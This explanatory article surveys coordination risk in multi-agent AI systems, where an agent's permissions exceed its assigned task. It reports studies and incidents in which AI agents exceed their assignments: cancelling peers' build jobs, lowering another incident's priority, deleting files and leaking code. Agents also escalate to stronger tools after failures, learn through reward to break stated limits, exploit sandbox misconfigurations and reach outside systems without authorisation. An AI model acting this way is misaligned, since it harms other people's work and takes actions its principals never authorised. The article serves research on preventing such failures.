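# Coordination risk when one AI agent exceeds the task scope another was built to handle

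## AI agents and how they divide work

Coordination risk is the chance that AI agents cause harm through how their actions combine, even if each agent would be harmless alone. It matters more as companies let several agents work on the same code, documents and customer requests. Developers build and test each agent on assumptions about how the agents around it will behave. When one agent goes beyond its own task, another can face a situation it wasn't built for, and this may damage work that the second agent was doing correctly. Most of the causes are ordinary features of how agents work and how people assign them tasks.

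### How an agent works

An *agent* is an AI system, here usually a language model with tools, that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program, the *harness*, that runs the model repeatedly and acts on what it writes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government funded, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. The paper reserves the word *agent* for systems with such a loop, so a program that sends a document to a model once and stores the answer does not count.

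Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test without specifying the steps. The harness sends the model the request, along with descriptions of the available tools, such as those for reading files and running commands. The model replies with text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which file to read. The harness reads that file and adds its contents to the text the model will see next. The model reasons about the contents, asks for an edit, asks to run the test again and reads the result. If the test still fails, the model tries something else.

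A model's *context* is all the input it has at a given moment: the instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of earlier tool calls. Its size is limited. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an agent that saves its plan to a separate memory because the system cuts the context short once it passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An agent's information about its current situation is limited to its context, so if a file changes after the agent reads it, the agent works from the old version until it reads the file again. Two copies of the same model running side by side have separate contexts, and neither has the other's information unless it passes between them.

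Tools let an agent edit files, send emails or stop running programs, with the same effects as if a person had done so. Some harnesses pause for a person's approval before certain actions, while others allow every action. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how one agent accidentally ran a command that shut down every command shell on its machine, including the one that kept the agent itself running.

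### Who works with whom

Every agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*. Two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows form a *multi-agent system*, even if nobody planned it. For example, two assistants that belong to different employees and edit the same spreadsheet form a multi-agent system.

Coding and research products often put one agent, the *orchestrator*, in charge. It splits up the job, assigns the parts to other agents, its *subagents*, and combines their results. In the research system that Anthropic describes, a lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and starts three to five subagents that search at the same time. The lead agent reads their findings and decides whether it needs more, and a last agent adds the citations. The engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools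 and sources, and clear task boundaries. When the lead agent wrote little more than an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked.

In other systems, work passes along a line of specialist agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service desk with one agent for sorting requests, one for technical troubleshooting and one for escalation. A *handoff* is the passing of work, information or instructions from one agent to another, and details can get lost in it. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in their 2026 report. A contractor tells a company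 chatbot that they need to fly to Sydney for a conference and stay two nights. The chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text summary, which leaves out the departure city and ticket class because the contractor never mentioned them. The booking agent assumes the contractor is a typical traveller, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with compulsory fields would have stopped the booking until somebody supplied the missing details.

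Agents can also work as peers, with none in charge. Carlini set 16 copies of Claude to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, in a shared code repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a folder, and if two tried to claim the same task, the version-control software forced the later one to choose again. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide up. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got them moving again by changing the test program so that each agent had different files to work on. The agents finished a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000.

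Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and response, but struggle when the other is a long-lived peer with its own goals. In its experiments, teams of 10 to 80 agents worked together to write a computer game. In the largest teams, two of the older models proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but chiefly because each agent kept to its own files, so some of the apparent progress in cooperation comes from agents avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted.

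Agents from different organisations also interact. A customer may send an AI assistant to deal with a company's service agent, and Reid and colleagues caution that a company can mistake such a system for a closed one because its designers had human customers in mind. Inside one organisation, a single owner can reconfigure every agent to fix a problem. Agents from different organisations may be bound by a contract or a platform's terms, but on the open internet they may share no rules.

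### Messages and shared state

In all these arrangements, agents affect one another by sending messages or by changing something that others use. Files, queues, databases and other records that several agents can read or change are called their *shared state*.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a feature of its coding agent in which a lead agent starts several teammates, each with its own context. The teammates message one another and pick jobs from a shared task list, which has a lock to stop two of them from claiming the same job. The lock doesn't cover the code itself, and Anthropic warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's changes. Users of other parallel modes can give each agent a separate copy of the code. Agent teams lack that separation, according to Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, so somebody has to divide up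 the files beforehand.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish private from shared state by who can change it. Only the agent itself can directly alter its context and reasoning. Other agents can alter everything else, including its mailbox, so on this view messages are also shared state. Their standard example has two coding agents working on the same files. The first reads a file of helper functions and starts writing code that calls one of them, while the second tidies the file and renames that function. Both do their own jobs properly, but the program breaks because the new code calls a name that no longer exists. Long reasoning times make this problem worse. A model may reason for seconds or minutes, while a tool call takes milliseconds, so the files can change several times after an agent reads them and before it acts.

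### The task and the permission

People assign work to agents in everyday language. They state a goal and the agent selects the operations, a point Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. In their example, an assistant has to prepare a report from approved records. It could process the records locally or use an online service, which would give the records to another party. The person who asks for the report may never have thought about this choice.

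An agent's *task scope* is the set of actions and resources that its principal has assigned to it, whether or not any software enforces the limit. The limits are often a matter of common sense. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of the instruction to "update the project", which does not by itself cover editing a coworker's record. A human colleague would probably know that, but the instruction does not make it explicit for an AI agent.

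*Permission*, by contrast, is what the platform will technically let the agent do. Administrators usually grant it by role. Kanchi (2026) explains in *Permitted but Unauthorized* why permissions and assignments come to differ. Roles are broad and change slowly, while assignments are specific and can change every hour, and no organisation rewrites its access rules for every ticket. Agents also tend to inherit access from someone else. If an employee's single sign-on opens six systems, an agent in that employee's browser may reach all six, even though its job concerns only one. At the financial technology start-up in *Who Approved This?* (2026), coding agents worked through a person's account, so the platform's records did not show who had really acted. Written instructions did not restrain the agents. In a Claude Code team, teammates also generally start with the lead agent's permission mode,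 however narrow the job the lead gives them.

An AI agent's permissions usually extend beyond its task, as do those of human staff. An engineer with access to live systems who restarts another team's service without being asked has caused an incident, even though no software prevented it. Kanchi goes further and argues that permissions cannot be fitted to each task at scale. That may be too strong, since Zhou and Zhang survey several research systems that come close, for instance by issuing a credential whose limits match the task description or by granting only the permissions that an agent's proposed plan requires. In some of these systems, however, a language model sets the limits and can set them badly. Kanchi's account still seems the safer one to assume for today's shared infrastructure.

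Kanchi built a small simulation to measure how often agents use permissions that go beyond their assigned work. Two coding agents share a build system, which compiles and tests software before release. Agent A is responsible for one release and agent B for another. Each release has its own pipeline, a sequence of automated jobs that must all pass before a deadline, and both pipelines queue for the same limited pool of machines. Each agent's written instructions specify which pipeline is its own, but both agents are project maintainers, so either can cancel any job or restart any pipeline in the project.

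If A cancels one of B's jobs, B's pipeline fails. If A restarts B's pipeline, B loses its finished work and its place in the queue. The build system allows both actions and logs each as an ordinary step by an authorised user. A does not need to do either, because it can finish by round 9 or 10 if it manages its own jobs well, and the deadline is round 12. Cancelling B's job is therefore within A's permissions but outside its task scope, and it can make B miss its release even if B makes no mistakes.

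### How common such systems are in 2026

For their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They present their findings as a snapshot of the middle of the year. The sample was small, judging by the ten people they thank by name. Companies mostly used agents internally, for work that a person or a program could check afterwards, such as coding and research. They also commonly used tightly restricted agents with customers, for routine jobs like extracting information from documents or answering standard queries.

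Deliberate coordination between agents was rare. The 2025 report described a hypothetical personnel agent that processes a new employee and deals directly with an IT agent and a payroll agent. A year later, the same researchers had yet to see any organisation connect agents across business functions in this way through explicit protocols. Coding tools were an exception, because they automatically start worker agents to handle parts of a job. Some customer-facing systems chained several agents together, but usually with one clean handoff that passed along the full context, and often with only one agent active at a time, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

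Multi-agent systems can form without anyone planning them. Productivity agents that serve different people in the same organisation encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Software defaults can also produce unplanned systems. Claude Code's experimental team feature is off by default, but Anthropic notes that once a user enables it, the program can form a team nobody requested and does not ask for confirmation before launching a teammate.

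AI laboratories are well ahead of ordinary businesses in using teams of agents. One Anthropic team of agents completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. In another Anthropic project, 45 agents sharing a discussion forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Consumers are also quickly adopting general-purpose personal agents such as OpenClaw, which no company risk department has to approve. Some of these agents already act as customers, dealing with restricted service agents that businesses built to serve people.

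## What it means to exceed the scope another agent was built for

In Kanchi's simulation of a shared build system, agent A could cancel a job that belonged to agent B, although A's instructions covered only its own release. The damage depends on B as well as A. An exact definition of the failure therefore has to include both what A's principal asked it to do and what B's developers prepared it to handle.

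### Permission, assignment and overstep

Let *P* be the set of actions the platform permits A to take, and let *D* be the part of *P* that A's principal has assigned to it. Kanchi, who uses this notation, defines a violation as a state-changing action in *P* but outside *D*. Such an action is an *overstep*. In the build system, *P* contains every command to cancel or restart a job in the project, while *D* contains only those that act on A's own pipeline.

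The definition excludes commands that the platform blocks, since these lie outside *P* and do not affect B. It also excludes reading another agent's file, which may breach confidentiality but does not change the file. The agent's intent does not matter. Kanchi's detector is a fixed program that checks whether the platform permitted the action, whether the written assignment record gave the resource to a different agent, and whether the resource changed. It does not check for harm, though Kanchi counts harm among the things that make a violation serious, along with an explicit assignment and a legitimate way for the agent to finish its own work.

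### What the other agent relies on

Let *E*, for environment, be B's operating assumptions. These are the states of the world and the behaviour of other agents, including A, for which somebody has shown that B works. The idea comes from software verification, where researchers prove that programs do what their specifications require.

*Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) proposes a way to specify programs that run side by side and change the same variables. Each program gets a rely-condition, which describes the changes its developer may expect from other programs, and a guarantee-condition, which limits the changes it may make. If another program breaks the rely-condition, the specification no longer constrains what the first one does. Two programs can run together safely only if each one's guarantee is at least as strong as what the other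 relies on. Jones wanted developers to prove this before they built the programs separately.

*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives a small example in which two processes find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until the numbers are equal. Process A owns the number *a*, process B owns *b*, and each may reduce its own number only when that number is the larger. B reduces *b* by first copying *a* into its own memory and then subtracting the copy from *b*.

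Two processes, A and B, can find the greatest common divisor of *a* = 12 and *b* = 18 by repeated subtraction. B copies the 12 and reduces *b* to 6, A then reduces *a* to 6, and the answer is 6. But if A changes *a* to 9, out of turn, just after B has made its copy, B still subtracts 12. That leaves 9 and 6, and the processes settle on 3, which is wrong for 12 and 18 and also for 9 and 18. B followed its instructions exactly, but it worked from a *stale view*, an outdated picture of shared state. A coding agent has the same problem when another agent edits a file it has already read.

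This style of specification is called *assume-guarantee* reasoning, in which B guarantees a result only while its environment meets an assumption. Abadi and Lamport add that B must keep its guarantee at least one step longer than the environment keeps the assumption. Without this condition, a program could fail first and still meet its specification because another program broke the assumption later.

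Abadi and Plotkin show why ownership matters in *A Logical View of Composition*. If two processes each own a variable, and each promises never to lower its own as long as the other keeps the same promise, then neither variable ever goes down. This apparently circular argument holds because only one process writes to each variable. When a process oversteps by writing to the other's variable, we can no longer infer that the whole system works because its parts do.

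Several researchers have applied these ideas to language-model agents. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe an agent that issues refunds after looking up the authorised limit in a separate service. The contract assumes that the service supplies valid information and guarantees that the agent never refunds more than the limit. Their monitor distinguishes a failed assumption from a broken guarantee and can block the agent's next action in either case. *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) proposes simpler contracts, which list the documents each agent must receive and produce. These help separate a coding agent's job from a reviewer's, but they don't cover what other agents may do to shared files in the meantime.

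Language models also weaken the guarantee. Nobody can prove that a language model will behave correctly, so Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use guarantees that hold with a certain probability. They also use the engineering concept of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is certified to act. Outside that domain the later guarantees lapse, however capable the system is. The researchers call extending this work to several agents the most important unfinished work in the field.

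In practice developers rarely write *E* down. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, even though the systems will soon interact. Under Jones's convention, a program with no stated conditions relies on shared variables never changing and guarantees nothing about its own effects. That is a fair description of an agent tested only in isolation. Such an agent may still cope when other agents change things, but nobody has shown that it will.

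### Four cases

Whether A's action lies in *D* is separate from whether it keeps B inside *E*, so there are four combinations. A second simulation by Kanchi helps illustrate them. Two agents each own one security incident and must resolve it before a deadline. To do so, an agent needs an escalation slot, which the system gives to the more severe incident. Either agent can change both incidents, although its written assignment covers only one.

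If A stays inside *D* and B stays inside *E*, the system works as planned. A takes the slot for its own incident at the correct severity, and B waits its turn. In a simulated schedule that respects these priorities, both agents finish with two rounds to spare.

A can also leave *D* without taking B outside *E*. Suppose A lowers the severity of B's incident and takes the slot. B loses time but may still have enough. In 40 runs without any safeguard, pairs of agents using Anthropic's older model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced at least one such overstep in 27. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of those 27 runs and finished on time in the other 12. The same kind of overstep can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how much spare time B has.

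In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, A takes B outside *E* while staying inside *D*. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2. Each model followed the rules it had learned, and neither was prepared for a driver with different rules. Another example is a coding agent that renames a function while another agent is writing code that calls it.

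In the central case, a single action takes A outside its assignment, *D*, and B outside the conditions it was built for, *E*. Suppose A cancels one of B's jobs in the build system. In all of B's tests, pipelines failed only because of faulty code, so B concludes that its code is faulty and starts rewriting correct code. The rewrite is within B's assignment and is sensible given what B can see. But it adds to the damage A caused, and anyone who reads only B's record would think B was at fault.

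An overstep is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a coordination failure. In the 12 runs where the other agent met its deadline, an overstep caused no failure, and the driving experiment had a failure with no overstep. Agents can also fail together by doing nothing. Abadi and Lamport describe two processes that each promise to reach the value 1 eventually, provided the other does. Each copies the other's value, and both start at 0, so both stay there. Two agents that each wait for the other's go-ahead would stall in the same way, and no definition based on actions can count that as an overstep, because neither agent acts.

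### Similar failures

*Scope creep* is the widening of what an agent does beyond its task scope, step by step or handoff by handoff. An agent asked to fix one test may fix the test beside it, then the setup file they share, then the settings of the whole build system. Each step looks small compared with the one before. In a chain of handoffs, the last agent may be following its instructions exactly, because each earlier agent described the task a little more broadly. *D* must therefore mean what the principal originally assigned, plus any changes the principal has made since. Defining it by the latest message would hide creep that happens through handoffs.

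*Goal drift* is a change in the agent's goal. Reid and colleagues describe agents that lose track of their task as their context grows, and groups of agents whose shared interpretation of a task moves away from what the principal meant. Goal drift can happen entirely inside *D*. For example, a research agent asked to compare three suppliers might write a long history of one of them and touch nothing it shouldn't. An agent can also overstep while still pursuing its original goal. In an earlier version of the incident simulation, nearly all the agents that interfered with the other incident did so when it was blocking their own.

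*Privilege escalation* enlarges *P*. The agent gains a power that nobody granted it, for example with a stolen password. No agent in Kanchi's runs stole a credential or got around a control. Security engineers call one awkward case a confused deputy. An agent without a certain permission asks a second agent that has it, and the second agent complies as if a principal had approved the request. The first agent's permissions don't formally change, but it can now do more through the second. By Kanchi's definition, the second agent overstepped, because the action was within its permissions and no principal had assigned it.

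Hammond and colleagues use *collusion* to mean unwanted and usually secret cooperation between agents at someone else's expense. An overstep requires no cooperation, and B may not notice it.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to work together despite a shared objective. *Conflict* occurs between agents with different objectives, and covers any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. *Collusion* arises where people want the agents to compete. An agent that exceeds its scope can cause either miscoordination or conflict, depending on whom the agents work for. Two coding agents on one project share an objective, so the failure is miscoordination. If one employee's assistant cancels another employee's room booking while an equally good room is free,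 the failure is conflict.

How to classify Kanchi's competitive build-system runs depends on whether one counts the agents' objectives or the organisation's. Each agent's reward was 50 plus half the difference between its own score and the other's, so the two rewards always added up to 100 and neither agent could gain unless the other lost. For that reason, Hammond and colleagues exclude such cases from those where cooperation is desirable. But the organisation that owns the build system presumably wants both releases to ship, and by that standard the agents did much worse than they could have.

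It seems better, then, to treat the overstep as a possible cause of these failures than as a fourth type of failure. Hammond and colleagues already separate types of failure from risk factors, such as agents holding different information, that can lead to failure whatever the agents' goals are. Reid and colleagues likewise write that an agent misinterpreting what a principal meant can cause both miscoordination and action outside the agent's authority.

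### Hard examples

An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has overstepped, even if the service is back within seconds and no customer notices. If the other team built the service to survive restarts, the restart stays inside *E*. The case is harder to judge if the service was failing and its owners were asleep. Kanchi's detector would still flag the restart, but one of the things that make a violation serious would be missing, because the engineer had no other way to keep the system running. If company custom lets whoever is on call restart anything, the restart was inside *D* all along, even though nobody had written the custom down. Kanchi avoided the problem of unwritten permissions by giving each agent a clear written record of what it owned, and acknowledges that real assignments can be ambiguous.

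An overstep can also help another agent. Agent A's job is to run tests, but every night it also clears old files out of a shared folder, which nobody asked it to do. B stores its work there, and all the evidence that B works comes from months in which the folder never filled up. Then somebody notices and restricts A to its tests. The folder fills, and B fails because A has returned to its assigned task. In Jones's terms, B relied on something that A never guaranteed, and checking each agent's conditions against the other's would have shown the mismatch. The definition can handle this example only if *E* means the conditions under which B has actually worked, including those that B's developers never knew about.

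An assignment can also change while the agent is working. A may be halfway through a planned series of edits to a file when its principal gives the file to B. It is reasonable to judge each edit by the assignment in force when A makes it, so the remaining edits are oversteps even though the plan was originally proper. If nobody has told A about the change, A is hardly to blame. For long chains of delegation, Reid and colleagues recommend that a change or withdrawal of permission interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because a check at the start would miss it. Changes of assignment need the same treatment, and they are harder to enforce if the platform has no record of them. Kanchi did not test assignments that change during a run.

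### Does the failure need its own concept?

A sceptic could say that all this describes one agent's mistake, and that B's trouble would go away if A's developers stopped A from going outside its task. Hammond and colleagues apply a similar test when they exclude any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and an agent can overstep when no other agent is present. The sceptic is largely right about blame in the central case, because A failed first under Abadi and Lamport's rule about timing. The sceptic also has a good argument about prevention, since nearly all the missed deadlines in the incident simulation disappeared once Kanchi blocked actions outside *D*.

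The objection is weaker when it comes to predicting harm. An overstep made the other agent miss its deadline in some of Kanchi's runs but not in others, so A's record alone cannot show how much an overstep matters. Finding out requires testing A and B together. Reid and colleagues argue more broadly that agents that each pass their own safety evaluations can still fail as a system, and that harm sometimes comes from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive, which they call *diffuse causation*. Their argument supports a separate concept of coordination risk, but less so in the central case, where A's overstep usually is the decisive step. The separate concept is therefore more useful for testing and for working out afterwards what went wrong than for prevention.

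Others would ask B's developers to prepare it for more interference. Formally, they could, since Jones points out that a program with a weaker rely-condition can always replace the one specified. In the greatest common divisor example, B could compare the numbers and subtract in one indivisible step, which would leave no copy to go out of date. A coding agent can reread a file just before editing it. B's developers should take precautions like these, since they take little effort.

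Indivisible steps don't solve everything. If A changes its number from 12 to 9, an indivisible step gives 9, which is correct for 9 and 18 but useless to the person who wanted the answer for 12 and 18. B can't recover the 12 unless somebody kept a copy. More generally, Abadi and Lamport state that no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment. Their example is a circuit designed to receive a 0 or a 1 that instead receives a voltage halfway between. In Jones's example, several tasks search a list for the first item that passes a test. Each relies on the list staying the same, and if the list could change at any time, nobody could prove anything useful about the tasks.

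Preparing an AI agent more broadly may also lead it to overstep in new ways. For example, an agent built to undo another agent's changes when a job is cancelled needs permissions over that agent's work and has a reason to use them. Widening *E* makes sense where B can easily check the current state for itself. Where A can destroy something B cannot reconstruct, the protection has to come from limits on A.

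## Why agents go beyond their task

A's developers need to know why it goes beyond its task so that they can limit it sensibly. An agent that misreads a vague request needs a different remedy from one that gets more reward when its peer fails. Researchers have measured several causes, mostly in agents that work alone. The causes often combine, because a broad permission does no damage until something gives the agent a reason to use it.

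### How often agents overstep

The broadest measurement is AuthorizationBench, from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark starts from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its principal had asked. The cases come from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each one, the researchers wrote a contract containing the instruction, the criteria for completing the job, and the specific actions that would go too far. In one case, the principal asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a programming forum. One agent posted the principal's sensitive code in a forum reply without authorisation, then reported the correct fix.

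The researchers expanded the set to 286 tasks by changing one feature of a case at a time, such as the field of work or the pressure that pushes the agent to overstep. Every task takes place in a simulated workplace where the agent can finish the job properly but can also take the forbidden action. The agent can message its principal, played by another language model, which answers questions but doesn't watch the work. Four models attempted every task in three harnesses and at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model judged each run against its contract, and a human annotator agreed with the model's verdict on oversteps in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

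Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of any combination, 10.5%, and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the highest, 26.6%. These figures count anything a contract forbids, including some disclosures of information, so the measure is wider than Kanchi's, which counts an overstep only if it changes another agent's resource. They leave out oversteps that the contract's writers did not foresee.

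Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious pressure (17.6%). In each of the 87 pairs of tasks compared, one version contained text planted by a hostile third party, such as a forged approval, and the other contained an everyday office pressure, such as a proper procedure that took more steps than a shortcut or an old instruction that still seemed to apply. Developers have worked hard to make models resist planted instructions, which may explain the gap, but the benchmark results are not enough to confirm that. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3% of runs) as at high effort (19.1%).

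Agents that messaged the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. The difference remains after adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, but it is only a correlation. Agents may ask more often when the limit is easy to see, and they would be less likely to cross such a limit anyway. Real principals may also be slow to reply, change their minds, or approve a request because of how the agent words it.

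AuthorizationBench tests single agents in runs of about five minutes and at most 35 turns, so it can't show how one agent's overstep affects another, or how far an agent's scope expands over several days.

Users' own accounts cover longer periods but are much harder to turn into rates. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They used a language model to help identify 4,367 posts in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. Those posts contained 6,623 separate failures. In 7.5% of the failures the agent worked on something outside its task, and in 4.2% it took a consequential step without asking. These percentages are shares of reported failures, so they don't measure how often tasks go wrong or how many users have had the problem.

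Reddit reports may not even rank failures correctly by how common they are. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of particular failures and asked whether they had experienced them. How often these users had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Five of the 17 users asked about an agent getting around a security control had experienced it, although such cases made up only 1.3% of the Reddit failures. The users also thought the most serious failures would be the hardest to notice. Oversteps that harm someone else's agent are probably especially easy to miss, because the user sees a finished job and the damage is in another person's work.

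### Limits that nobody stated

People rarely list what an agent should leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of some live passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

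To measure how much an explicit limit helps, the researchers wrote 76 coding tasks in two versions that differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the agent could touch. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped with the paragraph, but did so in 13 of the 76 tasks (17.1%) without it. Removing the paragraph also raised the rate for two other models, by 12 and 17 percentage points.

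The size of this effect is uncertain, however. The 76 tasks were hand-picked, and Qu and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. When they tested 500 tasks that also varied the wording, the number of files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. It seems safe to conclude that a stated limit helps, but not that it removes most oversteps. If an agent's test instructions state the limit and real users don't, the test will make the agent look more careful than it is.

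AuthorizationBench includes several other ways a limit can become unclear. A phrase may have two sensible readings, or a standing setting may contradict the current request. In a long job, an agent can also lose track of a limit. If the principal says at the start that one customer's records are off limits, and the agent then reads hundreds of ordinary documents, that limit may drop out of its context or lose its influence on what the agent does next.

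An agent can gradually exceed its task as it works. Suppose an agent is repairing one module and finds a similar fault in the next, which belongs to another agent. The original request did not mention the second module, and that request is now a small part of the agent's context, so the agent may fix the second fault too. Once it has, it has less reason to treat that module as another agent's responsibility.

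### Training that rewards finishing

Clear instructions would not be enough if training taught agents to ignore them. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behaviour that earned the most reward becomes more likely. The reward usually depends on the finished work. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied what happens when an agent can finish more work by breaking a rule.

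In Shen's main task, an agent completes jobs partly on its own machine and partly by calling an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but the software allows more, and extra calls get more real work done. The untrained model exceeded the limit in 27.1% of attempts. After training that rewarded only the work, it did so in 75.0%, and its output rose from 0.675 to 0.908, where 1 is all the work available. The reward measured useful work accurately, and someone looking only at output would have thought the training had gone well.

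Shen then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent had broken the limit. Let *V*<sub>c</sub> be the highest reward an agent can earn within the rules and *V*<sub>s</sub> the highest it can earn by breaking them. A penalty of λ makes obedience pay better only if

λ > *V*<sub>s</sub> − *V*<sub>c</sub>.

For example, if the best rule-abiding run earns 0.7 and the best rule-breaking run earns 1.0, the penalty must be more than 0.3 to make breaking the rule the worse option. Shen set it at 1. The model trained this way exceeded the limit in 8.3% of attempts and did about as much work as the untrained one. When the instructions allowed more calls, it used them and its output rose to 0.965, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

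A model can learn to break rules even when most of its training tasks don't reward it for doing so. In another version, only a quarter of the training tasks made rule-breaking profitable. At first the model broke the rules much less than one trained entirely on such tasks, but after further training, 97.9% of its attempts at the outside-service task included a profitable violation. Some real training tasks probably have this flaw without anybody noticing.

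Shen's agent trained only on finished work also became less careful about permissions that changed midway. In one task, the owner of a data release replaces an approval after the agent has started. This agent published under the old approval, while the agent trained with the penalty obtained the new one first. Another agent relying on the release made under the old approval would have received correct data under terms that no longer applied.

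These experiments used one small model, with about 4 billion parameters, and simulated tasks that Shen designed so that breaking rules would increase the reward. They show that rewarding finished work can teach a model to exceed a stated limit, but not how often this happens in the training of commercial models. Shen suspects that stronger models could learn subtler violations but has not tested this. The penalty also requires a program that can detect exactly when the agent has broken a rule. With several agents, the reward would also have to account for each agent's effect on the others' work. If A's reward counts only A's output, it does not fall when A's calls use up an allowance that B also needs.

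### Strong tools and failed attempts

Agents with broader permissions than their task requires often use them anyway. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario offered six tools that could do the job, three of which had more power or access than it needed. For a question about a calendar, for example, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one could also open emails and files. Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool than necessary in more than 30% of scenarios. Three models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did so in fewer than 10%.

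Obstacles made the unnecessary use of stronger tools more common. The researchers had the weaker tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The researchers count all of these choices as unnecessary because an untried weaker tool remained. That is a strict standard, since a person who had watched two tools fail might also pick the one that seemed most likely to work. Choosing a stronger tool is also not always an overstep, because the principal may have assigned the agent all six tools. But it increases the damage the agent's next mistake can do.

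Agents go beyond their task partly because they do not realise how powerful their tools are. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the same scenarios on eight models, this time stating each tool's level of privilege in its description. This cut unnecessary use of the stronger tools by up to half, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. Most models, though, mainly delayed using the stronger tools, and still turned to them after getting stuck with the ordinary ones.

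Something similar has happened outside simulations. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found the first three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, models in its internal tests also exploited configuration mistakes in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to restrict what they could reach, but none of these cases compromised an outside system. The tests in the first three incidents ran without the misuse safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products, so they are poor evidence of how often such incidents occur in normal use, but they do show that an agent may use access that nobody meant to give it.

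When several agents are working, the obstacle one faces can be another's legitimate work, as in Kanchi's earlier incident simulation. Unlike a broken connection, that work belongs to another agent, so removing it damages that agent's task.

### Listed options and rewards for beating a peer

Kanchi tested directly what leads one agent to act against another. The experiment uses the shared build system in which A and B each have a release to ship by round 12. Both agents run on the same model, and nobody tells either to interfere. A's reward is

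*R*<sub>A</sub> = (1 − λ)*S*<sub>A</sub> + λ(50 + (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/2),

where *S*<sub>A</sub> and *S*<sub>B</sub> are the two agents' scores, 100 for a release that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Here λ sets how much the reward depends on the comparison with the peer. At λ = 0 an agent earns its own score, and at λ = 1 only the difference counts.

Suppose λ = 1, A's release is going to fail and B's is going to succeed. A will then earn 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If A cancels one of B's jobs, B's pipeline fails and its score drops to 0, so A earns 50 + (0 − 0)/2 = 50 even though its own release still fails. B's reward falls from 100 to 50. At λ = 0, A would earn 0 either way, so it would have no reason to cancel B's job.

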